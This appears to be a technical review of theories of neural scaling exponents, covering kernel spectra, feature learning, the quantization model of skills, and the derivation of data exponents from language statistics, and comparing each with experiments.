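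The geometric theory is a special case of the spectral one. On a region with d coordinates, there are about m^d waves with frequency up to m, so the k-th direction has a frequency of about k^(1/d). A smooth kernel has little weight at high frequencies. If it has r continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as k^(−(1+r/d)). Bahri and colleagues use this classical result to connect the spectrum to the dimension. If the kernel is no smoother than that, b = 1 + r/d. An appendix of *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) derives b = (d + 1)/d, the r = 1 case, for a neural tangent kernel.

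If the target has s derivatives, its power beyond frequency m falls as m^(−2s), which is k^(−2s/d) because k grows as m^d. So a − 1 = 2s/d, which is also the model exponent obtained by dividing the data manifold into regions. Setting s = 2 gives Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d.

The kernel's smoothness affects the time exponent but not this model exponent. With d = 12 and s = 2, the model exponent is 0.33 for both the tangent kernel (b = 13/12) and a smoother kernel with b = 2, but the time exponent is 0.31 for the tangent kernel and 0.17 for the smoother one. Two architectures trained on the same data and target can therefore have losses that fall at the same rate with parameters but at different rates with training time.

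### A test on images

To test the theory, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan used a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network for images, to tell pictures of living things from pictures of objects in CIFAR-5M, a greatly enlarged version of CIFAR-10. They computed the neural tangent kernel of the untrained network at several widths and found that its kth eigenvalue fell as k^(−2.0). The share of the task that the top k directions left unexplained fell as k^(−0.15). So b = 2 and a − 1 = 0.15, and the predicted compute exponent is 0.15/3 = 0.05.

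They then trained linearized versions of the network, whose kernel cannot change, and the loss closely followed this prediction. This is a strong result because they derived the slope from measurements made before any training. An exponent of 0.05 is very poor, because halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

The same architecture performed better when the researchers trained it without linearization, and its loss fell along a substantially steeper line. The kernel of these networks kept changing throughout training, whereas the theory assumes that it stays fixed.

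### When training changes the spectrum

Feature learning means that the network changes its kernel, and hence the kernel's spectrum, while it trains. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) added this to their earlier model in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*. They let the network's initial features, which had been frozen, evolve at a speed set by a constant γ. Setting γ to zero recovers the fixed kernel.

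Let β = (a − 1)/b, the time exponent of the fixed kernel. The task is "hard" for that kernel when β is below 1, because so much of the target's power lies in directions with small eigenvalues that fitting it exactly would require infinitely large weights. As training goes on, the weights keep growing, and the kernel grows with them.

Suppose the loss falls as t^(−χ). In the model, the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), so the progress accumulated by step t is of order t^(2−χ) instead of t. The network has learned t^((2−χ)/b) directions, and the loss is this number raised to the power −(a − 1). For the two descriptions of the loss to agree, χ must equal β(2 − χ), which gives

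χ = 2β/(1 + β)

For very hard tasks, this is nearly double the original time exponent. If β is above 1, the formula would give χ above 1, so the kernel would stop growing and feature learning would not change the slope, though it still lowers the prefactor.

The model exponent stays at a − 1 in every case, because the network can only reweight the N features it started with. Combining it with the new time exponent gives these compute exponents:

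| Task | Fixed kernel | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, β < 1 | (a − 1)/(1 + b) | 2(a − 1)/(a + b + 1) |
| Easy, β between 1 and 2 − 1/b | (a − 1)/a | the same |
| Very easy, β > 2 − 1/b | 1 − 1/(2b) | the same |

With a = b = 1.5, feature learning raises the time exponent from 0.33 to 0.50 and the compute exponent from 0.20 to 0.25. With the values measured for the Wide ResNet, the compute exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.07, so halving the loss would take about 15,000 times more compute instead of a million times more. Bordelon and colleagues argue that most real tasks are hard in this sense, which would explain why fixed-kernel theories predict slopes that are too shallow.

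The steeper slope takes over only after about γ^(−1/(1−χ)) steps. In the a = b = 1.5 example, making γ ten times smaller delays the change a hundredfold. A developer who measured the slope on short runs of a recipe with weak feature learning would get the fixed-kernel exponent and underestimate the slope that longer runs would reach.

Feature learning also means that the Chinchilla refit no longer implies an impossible spectrum. Solving for β and b with χ = 0.37 and a model exponent of 0.35 gives β = 0.23 and b = 1.5, while the original fit gives b = 2.1. This shows only that the refitted exponents are compatible with the theory, because the theoretical model uses squared error and plain gradient descent, while language models use a different loss and optimizers that rescale the gradient.

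#### What happened in real networks

The first experiments used inputs on a circle, where the researchers could set both a and b. The target was a sum of waves whose amplitudes fell as a power of the frequency. The network was a four-layer ReLU network, and in some runs they raised the ReLU to a higher power, which makes the network's function smoother and so increases b. The measured time exponents closely matched the predictions, both when the researchers changed the target and when they changed only the activation function.

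For example, if the amplitudes fall as 1/frequency, the formula gives a time exponent of 0.67 for a ReLU network and 0.40 for a squared-ReLU network on the same data. The universal claim therefore fails here, and the setting is simple enough to leave little room for other explanations. The model exponent is 1 for both networks, because on a circle their kernels have the same eigenfunctions in the same order.

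The new exponent fitted image data less consistently. It fitted well on MNIST-1M, a set of synthetic digits, but on CIFAR-5M the loss first followed the predicted line and then fell faster, most clearly in networks with strong feature learning. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that real networks may build features outside the span of the initial ones, which their model does not allow. If so, the spectrum of the untrained network gives a conservative estimate of the slope, and no theory predicts how much better the trained network will do.

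Bordelon and colleagues also predict that feature learning preserves the ranking of architectures, because 2β/(1 + β) rises with β. If so, a developer could compare the kernels of untrained architectures to find which will scale best with training time. They say that this needs more testing.

In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyze two other solvable models of feature learning, both simple nonlinear architectures. They find that the exponents depend on the number of samples and on the weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights. In these models, a developer could change the exponent by adjusting the weight decay while keeping the data and architecture the same.

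#### Evidence from transformers

Researchers cannot compute the full kernel of a large language model, but *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of which part of its spectrum is in use. This "spectral position" takes little compute and can be calculated from the gradients for individual examples. It is the average eigenvalue, as a share of the total, weighted by how much of the current error lies in each direction. It is near 1 when the network is learning from its strongest directions and near 0 when it is learning from the weak ones in the tail.

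They trained Llama-style transformers of several sizes on short synthetic stories and on predicting the next pixel of CIFAR-5M images. On both tasks, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in the small models, while the large ones went further into the tail. The same ordering by size held in vision transformers under a parameterization that keeps the strength of feature learning the same at every width. The kernel theory attributes this behaviour to N, and here it appears in networks that learn features and use AdamW.

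Feature learning also helped in the way the theory suggests. When Nikolaou and colleagues trained only the last layer on top of random, frozen layers, the overall size of the kernel stayed constant. When they trained the whole network, it grew enough to offset about one order of magnitude of the fall in spectral position. They did not measure a or b, so the experiments support the mechanism but do not test the exponents.

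### How much of the spectrum comes from the data

Both a and b can depend on the architecture as well as the data, because they come from averaging K(x, x′) over the data, and the kernel K comes from the architecture. If the data alone determined them, the spectral theory would imply that scaling exponents don't depend on the recipe, at least among learners with the same degree of feature learning.

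The data's own spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which measure how much the inputs vary along each main direction. In photographs, a few directions hold most of the variation, and the variance along the rest falls off roughly as a power law. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximate recipe for computing the kernel's spectrum from the data's. It covers kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, which include the kernels of very wide fully connected networks. In this approximation, the eigenfunctions are polynomials in the inputs' coordinates along the main directions, and each eigenvalue is a product of variances times a coefficient that depends on the kernel. If two directions have variances 0.5 and 0.2, the eigenfunction that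 multiplies their coordinates has an eigenvalue of 0.1 times the kernel's coefficient for products of two coordinates.

Karkada and colleagues prove this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. On real images, including ImageNet, it was accurate enough to predict how the error of kernel regression falls with the number of examples, using only the covariance matrix and a polynomial description of the target. On CIFAR-5M, feature-learning fully connected networks learned these polynomials in the predicted order.

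Because of these products, a kernel's spectrum can decay with the same exponent as the data's. Suppose the variances fall as j^(−α). The products of two variances are then (i·j)^(−α), and about X·ln X pairs have i·j below X. The k-th largest product is therefore about (ln k/k)^α, which is the original power law with a logarithmic correction. The kernel's coefficients change the prefactor but not the exponent.

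*Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) makes this precise for polynomial kernels on Gaussian data, and *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) works out the consequences for the loss. If α is above 1, the kernel's eigenvalues fall with the same exponent as the data's, up to logarithms, so b = α. If α is between 0 and 1, the spectrum has gaps and no single power law describes it. When the data vary equally in every direction (α = 0), the loss falls in steps, because learning the part of the target that involves products of m inputs takes about d^m examples, where d here is the number of inputs. Even with α above 1, Rizzi and colleagues find a smooth power law only if the target's power falls fast enough. Otherwise the model learns each part of the target abruptly.

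#### Inheritance in networks of finite width

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, studied a single network layer with random weights and a polynomial activation function. They proved that the layer's outputs keep the exponent of its inputs, again for α above 1 and up to logarithms. Because of the logarithms, the measured slope can be well below α. For Gaussian data with α = 1.31, the slope they measured over the 11th to 200th eigenvalues after one layer was only 1.06 to 1.17 with quadratic and cubic activations, and the inherited exponent appears only at much higher ranks.

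They also followed CIFAR-10 images through three architectures. The spectrum stayed close to a power law in every layer, but the slope drifted:

| Spectrum | Decay exponent |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 1.35 |
| Last layer of a trained ResNet-20 | 1.40 |
| Last layer of a trained convolutional network | 1.46 |
| Last layer of a trained fully connected network | 1.53 |

Paquette and colleagues point out that this drift is no larger than the effect of the logarithms in one layer, so the true exponents may all be equal. But the differences would still matter to a forecast, because the model exponent for a target with a = b is b − 1, which would be 0.40 for the ResNet and 0.53 for the fully connected network. Before training, the ResNet's layers had slopes between 1.13 and 1.34, so training also changes the spectrum.

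Bordelon and colleagues measured b = 2.0 for a Wide ResNet kernel on CIFAR-5M, much steeper than the 1.35 of CIFAR-10 images. The two figures come from different versions of the data and different ranges of the spectrum, and the tangent kernel involves every layer, not just the last. Still, a gap this large suggests that the architecture contributes a good deal. A convolutional network treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, so the product rule does not apply to its kernel.

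The circle is the opposite extreme from power-law data. Its inputs vary equally in both directions, so their variance doesn't decay from one direction to the next, and the activation function alone determines b. Rizzi and colleagues cite a 1960s result for the cases in between. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, the tails of the data distribution and the smoothness of the kernel together determine how the spectrum decays.

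The spectral theory therefore predicts that scaling exponents are independent of the recipe only where the data's decay dominates the kernel's. For fixed kernels, the conditions are fairly clear: the variances fall faster than 1/j, and the kernel is a polynomial in the inner product of its inputs. These conditions define a universality class, and a developer could check them before training. Transformers and convolutional networks treat input positions unequally, so they do not plainly belong to this class, and optimizers that rescale the gradient can reshape the spectrum further. For such a recipe, a developer would have to measure a and b with the recipe's own kernel. On CIFAR-5M, even a forecast made this way was too pessimistic once the network learned features.

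## Skills used with unequal frequency: the quantization model

The kernel theory ranks what a network can learn by eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues depend partly on the architecture. The quantization model instead ranks skills by how often they help predict the data. In English text, a network needs to form plurals far more often than it needs the multiplication table, which it needs more often than the capital of a small country. If these frequencies set the scaling exponent, the exponent depends on the text rather than the architecture, and every network trained on that text learns the same skills in the same order.

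*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on three hypotheses. First, prediction breaks down into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and a network has either learned a quantum or not. Second, a well-trained network learns quanta in order of how much they reduce the loss, so a larger network has learned every quantum a smaller one has, and more. Third, the frequency with which predictions use a quantum falls as a power of its rank, as in Zipf's law for words. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, a 2026 paper on training with data from several domains, describes the model exponent as a "direct consequence of the power-law distribution of skills".

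### From frequencies to exponents

Suppose that a share p_k of all predictions needs the k-th most common quantum, and that p_k is proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is positive. (This a is the model exponent itself, which the kernel theory writes as a − 1.) Suppose also that each prediction needs at most one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the reducible loss is proportional to the share of predictions that need one of the others:

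L − E ∝ Σ k^(−(a+1)) over k > n ≈ n^(−a)/a

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta that fit in a network is proportional to N. The reducible loss then falls as N^(−a), so a_N = a.

To derive the data exponent, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains a fixed number τ of examples that use it. About D·p_k of the D examples use the k-th quantum, so the network learns quanta up to the n at which D·p_n = τ. This n grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)), so a_D = a/(a+1). In single-pass training, the time exponent has the same value if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

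If a = 1/3, the data exponent is 0.25. After the network has learned 1,000 quanta, about 8% of predictions still need one it lacks. Halving that share takes 8,000 quanta, and therefore eight times as many parameters. The 8,000th quantum is 16 times rarer than the 1,000th, so the network also needs 16 times as much data. Halving the reducible loss thus takes 8 × 16 = 128 times as much compute, so the compute exponent is 1/7.

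In the other direction, a data exponent of 1/3 requires a model exponent of 1/2. In general, a = a_D/(1 − a_D), which we can compare with the published fits:

| Fit | Measured data exponent | Model exponent this requires | Measured model exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.076 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

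The original Chinchilla fit comes fairly close to the predicted relation between the parameter and data exponents, but the refit does not. Havrilla and Liao's geometric theory implies the same relation, so the measured data exponents are too high for it as well. Michaud and colleagues compared their prediction with exponents from many earlier studies and judged the evidence too messy to settle whether it holds.

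The quantization model's prediction for the time exponent matches the kernel theory's if the target's power in each direction is proportional to the eigenvalue. The two theories disagree about training to convergence on a fixed dataset. The kernel theory gives equal data and model exponents in that case, so a model exponent of 1/3 implies a data exponent of 1/3, while the quantization model predicts 0.25.

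Even if all three hypotheses are true, a measured slope may differ from a. Michaud and colleagues also consider a network that can only guess the next token from its overall frequency when it lacks the quantum needed to predict it. The loss on such a token is higher when the missing quantum is rare, and the average loss falls as n^(−a) times a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. With a = 1/3, the local slope is 0.24 at 1,000 quanta and 0.28 at a million.

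A model by Hutter (2021) anticipated this idea. In it, a learner picks up a feature after seeing it once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) notes that this model produces a range of data exponents when feature frequencies follow Zipf's law. The same paper connects quanta to the dimension of the data. It describes datasets with percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters, and finds that a dataset is either mostly one low-dimensional manifold or a collection of separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The geometric theory would apply to the first kind of dataset and the quantization model to the second.

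### A dataset built to fit the hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must solve. Each subtask is assigned three of the remaining 100 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. Subtask i appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−1.4), so a is 0.4.

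"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, using Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, in training steps and in data. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier on the more common subtasks. This shows that a smooth scaling curve can be the sum of many sudden improvements.

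The predicted exponents were less accurate. The predicted time exponent was 0.29, but the measured one was 0.45. The time needed to learn a subtask grew as p^(−0.81), where p is its frequency, instead of p^(−1). That difference alone would raise the prediction only to 0.35, which is less than half of the gap. When Michaud and colleagues varied a, the model exponent was below a for small values and above it for large ones. The data exponent was well above the prediction for small a, although the number of subtasks that the networks eventually learned did grow as predicted. They think the loss deviated because they stopped training when the test loss was lowest, before the networks had learned some of the rarer subtasks. The frequencies in this dataset are known exactly, so these deviations must come from the learner and its training.

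### Looking for quanta in language models

Text does not come with a list of subtasks, so Michaud and colleagues tried to extract one from a trained network. They used seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Leaving out the largest model, which did not fit the trend, they found that the mean loss on the Pile fell with an exponent of 0.083. If a is 0.083, the frequencies of the quanta should fall as k^(−1.083).

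To find the quanta, they assumed that if a network uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, the gradients of the loss on those predictions point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted almost perfectly, leaving out those it could get by copying from earlier in the text, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense. In one, each token was the next number in a sequence, although the numbers differed. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, compared with the expected −1.08. They estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the result was compatible with the theory.

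The test is too imprecise to tell the competing exponents apart. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to a model exponent of 0.24, and an error of ±0.2 allows anything from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both Kaplan's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34. The comparison value of 0.083 is also doubtful, because it comes from a fit without a loss floor, and subtracting one would make the expected slope steeper. When Michaud and colleagues applied the same method to the sparse parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, they measured about −1.1.

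Michaud and colleagues also looked for sudden improvements on individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it fell at several. The theory can accommodate this if most predictions depend on several quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sudden drops may also be noise, since they had only one training run for each size. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

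### Board games, where the player makes the data

Nobody can change how often skills occur in natural text to see whether the exponent changes too, so Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero instead. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, using a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, together with a search through possible continuations. Its playing strength grows as a power of the number of parameters.

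Neumann and Gros used board positions as stand-ins for quanta and counted how often each one occurred. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between 0.8 and 1.0. The games' branching largely explains this. If every position allowed ten moves and players chose at random, there would be 10^m possible positions after m moves, and each would occur in one game out of 10^m. A position's frequency would then be roughly proportional to 1/rank. They found a similar power law when they simulated random play in the real games.

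Board positions can't be the quanta. The quantization model subtracts 1 from the frequency exponent to get the model exponent, and for board positions the result would be zero or negative, even though larger networks do play better. The study can still test whether networks learn common positions first and whether the two exponents move together.

On Connect Four, the networks' loss rose as positions became rarer. This is good evidence that frequency matters more than difficulty, because the common positions are harder. They occur early in the game and have more possible continuations, so a conventional solver takes far longer to evaluate them. But the loss rose smoothly, whereas the quantization model predicts a sharp step between positions a network has learned and those it has not. Neumann and Gros suggest that this is because positions are not independent skills.

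Neumann and Gros changed the frequencies by varying the temperature, which controls how randomly the program chooses among good moves. They did this only when the trained networks played one another, so the networks themselves stayed the same. Lowering the temperature made the tail of the frequency distribution steeper, and the exponent for playing strength changed with it, but the relation was not the straight line that the quantization model predicts. Neumann and Gros argue that the frequencies caused the change, because the program kept favouring the best moves throughout the range of temperatures in which the exponents changed. At the lowest temperatures, however, a few games that the program played repeatedly accounted for 75% to 90% of the positions, so it is unclear how much the tail mattered there.

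In self-play, "set by the data" can therefore mean set by the game or by the recorded games. The rules of the game determine how positions branch and are the same for every player, but which positions occur also depends on the network, the temperature and probably the search settings, all of which are part of the recipe. The game therefore fixes the general form of the frequency distribution but not its exact exponent. If the data means the recorded games, a developer who changes the recipe also changes the data, so a stable exponent could be due to an unchanged recipe.

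In two other games, Oware and Checkers, networks above a certain size played worse as they grew, which contradicts the assumption that scaling only adds skills. Both games end with few pieces on the board, so some late positions are very common. In Oware, the larger networks became better at evaluating late positions and worse at openings, which matter more for winning. A second set of Oware networks with different training settings reached higher playing strengths, so the point at which play began to worsen did not depend only on the game.

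### What the learner contributes

The gradients used to find quanta come from a particular trained network, and a different architecture might divide the same text into different skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that these quanta often do not match skills a person would recognize. To forecast the exponent of an untried recipe, a developer would need to count the quanta in the text before training the network.

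The same paper objects that the theory treats skills as independent. Multi-digit addition is hard to learn without single-digit addition, no matter how often multi-digit problems appear. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from language-model training checkpoints that networks learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Frequency is then only one factor in the order in which skills are learned, and if a network leaves out some common skills, its loss is higher than n^(−a).

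#### The domino effect

How long a rare skill takes to learn also depends on the optimizer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, instead of the expected ten times, and the network began to make rapid progress on it just as it finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

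They reproduced it in a simplified model with three optimizers. With plain gradient descent, the time needed for the rare task grew roughly as 1/p. With SignGD, which uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, the rare task took about twice as long as the common one, no matter how rare it was. The common task has the larger gradient, so it determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. After that, the rare task determines them, and SignGD takes steps of the same size as before. Adam's results fell in between.

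In the Domino model, which suits tasks with a strong hierarchy, a network learns skills strictly one after another. If each skill takes the same time, the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of steps, so the time exponent equals a instead of the quantization model's a/(a+1). This could explain why the quantization model tends to underestimate the exponent for data. The Chinchilla refit, with its nearly equal exponents for parameters and data, is much closer to the Domino model's prediction than to the quantization model's.

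Their Resource model covers the cases in between. Skills compete for the network's parameters according to the size of their gradients, and a constant w represents the resources that go to waste. For frequencies that fall as k^(−(a+1)), its equation implies that the time needed to learn n skills is approximately

t = c_1·n + c_2·w·n^(1+a)

where c_1 and c_2 are constants. As long as the first term is larger, the time exponent is a. Later the second term takes over, and the exponent falls to a/(a+1). With a = 1/3, the slope would go from 0.33 to 0.25 during a single run, and a forecast from the early part would be too optimistic. Liu and colleagues found that w falls with a lower learning rate and rises with smaller batches or noisier gradients, so the training settings would determine when the slope changes.

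All of this comes from simple models, and the domino effect was clear only for the first few skills and only when skill frequencies fell steeply. The theory implies that skill frequencies in language fall slowly, roughly as k^(−1.1) to k^(−1.35), which may be too slow for models to learn skills in a strict sequence.

#### The cost of each skill

The derivation also assumes that every quantum needs the same number of parameters. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which studies how the range of computations available to an architecture affects its scaling, instead lets the number of parameters and the number of examples needed vary from one quantum to another.

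If a better architecture halves the number of parameters each skill needs, it learns twice as many skills with the same N, and only the prefactor changes. If rarer skills need more parameters, with the number for the k-th skill growing as k^g, then learning n skills takes about n^(1+g) parameters and the model exponent is a/(1+g). With a = 1/3 and g = 1/2, it is 0.22 instead of 0.33. An architecture that needs no more parameters for rare skills than for common ones would therefore have a steeper slope on the same text. If the number of examples of the k-th skill needed to learn it grows as k^h, the data exponent is a/(1+a+h).

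The data could thus determine how often each skill is used without determining the exponents. Two recipes share both exponents if they divide the text into the same skills, learn them in the same order, and need parameters and examples that grow in the same way with skill rank. Checking these conditions for a new recipe would currently require training it. A power law in the loss does not confirm that skill frequencies follow one, because other mechanisms produce power-law losses even when the frequencies in the data do not follow a power law.

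### Training on repeated data

In the Chinchilla law, the terms for parameters and data are separate, so adding data reduces the loss by the same amount at every model size. In the quantization model, parameters and data both limit n, the number of skills learned, so a network too small to hold more skills gains nothing from extra data.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, in a setting with plenty of compute but little text, where networks make many passes over the same tokens. They trained transformers of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the training settings for each of the 20 combinations. Contrary to the Chinchilla law, the benefit of extra data grew with model size.

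They then fitted a law that Michaud derived from the quantization model in 2026, where U is the number of unique tokens:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+a)))^a

With unlimited data this reduces to a model exponent of a, and with an unlimited network to a data exponent of a/(1+a). Xu and colleagues also proposed a variant, SoftQ, with an additional constant for how sharply the loss switches from being limited by parameters to being limited by data. They compared both with the Chinchilla law and with a law that Muennighoff and colleagues designed for repeated data in 2023. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in nats:

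| Law | Fitted constants | Error, all 20 runs | Error, 400-million-token runs left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Quantization model | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The quantization law has the fewest constants, yet it has half the error of the Chinchilla law. SoftQ, the quantization law and the other two ranked in the same order on another group's independent runs. This is good evidence that parameters and data limit the same quantity, but weaker evidence that this quantity is a number of discrete skills, since any theory with a shared bottleneck could give a similar formula.

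The exponents remain uncertain because, as usual, they depend on the assumed loss floor. For an infinitely large network, the SoftQ fit gives a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, with U in billions of tokens. A data exponent of 0.125 corresponds to an a of 0.14. But the floor of 0.306 is far below both Chinchilla floors and the measured losses, which were around 3.3 with 100 million tokens. Subtracting a floor of 1.7 from the same curve between 100 and 400 million tokens gives a data exponent of 0.25 and an a of about 0.34, close to the Chinchilla model exponent. The text and tokens differ from Chinchilla's, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but changing the floor alone doubles the data exponent. Xu and colleagues used the same architecture and optimizer (AdamW) in every run, so their fits do not test whether a would stay the same if either changed.

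## Predicting the exponent from the statistics of language

The quantization model depends on a list of skills that researchers can extract only from a trained network. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (ICML 2026), Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart replace the list with two measurable properties of the text. The first is how fast the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the second is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The theory covers only the data exponent, and only for networks large enough and trained well enough that the amount of data is the only limit.

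### From correlations to an exponent

Suppose a predictor sees only the last n tokens. Its lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy H_n, the average uncertainty about the next token that remains after reading those n tokens. More context can only help, so H_n falls as n grows, towards a floor H_∞ that plays the role of the irreducible loss E. The theory assumes that the part above the floor follows a power law:

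H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

If γ is 0.325, doubling the context removes about 20% of the reducible loss.

A network has to learn from its training text how the token n places back helps predict the next one. The simplest clue is that some pairs of tokens occur n places apart more often than chance would produce. If two tokens each make up 1% of a text and their positions are unrelated, they occur n places apart about 100 times in a million positions. That count fluctuates by about 10 from sample to sample, so if the true rate is 110 per million, the excess is about the same size as the noise in a million tokens. If the true excess is only 1 per million, it takes 100 million tokens to reach the same point. The chance count is then 10,000, and the excess and the fluctuation are both about 100. A correlation ten times weaker therefore takes a hundred times as much data to detect.

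Cagnetta and colleagues record the excess for every pair of vocabulary items in a covariance matrix, one matrix for each distance n. They take its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the matrix, and assume that it falls as n^(−β). The sampling noise in the matrix shrinks as D^(−1/2), where D is the number of training tokens. The strongest pattern is just visible when the two are equal, at the distance

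n* = D^(1/(2β))

Beyond a certain distance, called the prediction horizon, the network can't distinguish real correlations from chance patterns in its training sample, so tokens further back don't improve its predictions.

The last step assumes that the network uses everything within the horizon as well as any predictor could. Its loss is then H_n at n = n*, and the reducible loss falls as (n*)^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β)). The data exponent is

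a_D = γ/(2β)

With β = 0.88, doubling the horizon takes 2^1.76 ≈ 3.4 times as much data. If γ is 0.325, doubling the horizon lowers the reducible loss by 20%, and halving that loss takes about 43 times as much data.

### The two measurements and the prediction

Counting sequences in text cannot give H_n directly because there are too many possible sequences. Even with the small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens that Cagnetta and colleagues used, there are about 550 billion of three tokens. They instead trained transformers on larger and larger samples of text and recorded the loss at each context length n. Each loss is an upper bound on H_n that tightens as D grows. At short contexts the losses stopped falling with more data, and the researchers estimated γ from those contexts. On TinyStories these were contexts of 1 to 16 tokens. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so few losses had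 settled that γ comes from a fit to three points.

Measuring β requires only counting. On TinyStories, the correlations followed a single power law up to a distance of 200 tokens, by which point most stories have ended. On WikiText, the slope changed at about 32 tokens, and β was measured from the part before the change because the horizon lay within that range.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
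| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, five smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, longest fit (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sizes) |

Most of the networks were GPT-2-style transformers with one of two position encodings. They had 98 million parameters, or up to 600 million on WikiText. The TinyStories experiments also included LLaMA-style transformers. The learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes over the text were tuned for each amount of data, and larger networks were tested to see whether they did better.

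The agreement is good, especially since the prediction has no constants adjusted to fit the learning curves. But on TinyStories the measured slope drifts down as the fit includes larger datasets, and the fit over the widest range barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the curve to depart from the prediction once the horizon approaches the longest context the network can read. A loss floor above zero would bend the curve in the same way.

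The evidence that the exponent differs between the two collections is weaker. The predictions differ by 0.044, or about 1.6 combined standard errors, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from β. The measured exponents clearly differ when the fits use the five smallest datasets, but the intervals from the longest fits overlap almost completely. An exponent of 0.155 would not be far wrong for either collection.

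#### One curve for all context lengths

The theory also predicts the learning curve at each context length n. The data needed to start using context n grows as n^(2β), and the loss approached with unlimited data falls as n^(−γ). On TinyStories, the learning curve for n = 20 should be the curve for n = 10 with the data multiplied by 3.4 and the loss reduced by 20%. If we divide the amount of data D by n^(2β) and multiply the loss by n^γ, all the curves should coincide.

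The curves aligned closely on both collections. On TinyStories the alignment became visibly worse when β moved outside its margin of error or γ moved outside the range 0.31 to 0.34. This is stronger evidence than the single slope, because the same two constants have to align many curves at once.

The LLaMA-style network was an exception, because its curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the 0.88 measured from the text. With β = 0.65 the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the network's overall loss followed the 0.185 predicted with β = 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this. Since β is supposed to be a property of the text, the result may mean that the amount of data needed to use a distant token depends partly on the architecture.

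They also compared γ across very different models. Mamba is a neural network that reads text in order and updates a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Infini-gram predicts by looking up what followed similar contexts in the training text, without using a neural network. At short contexts, both gave the same curve of loss against n as the transformers, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the data. The data exponent, however, also depends on how fast a model learns to use its context.

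### The loss floor again

The theory describes the loss above H_∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the loss on log-log axes without subtracting H_∞. Their exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 can therefore be compared with Kaplan's 0.095, but not with Chinchilla's 0.28 or 0.37.

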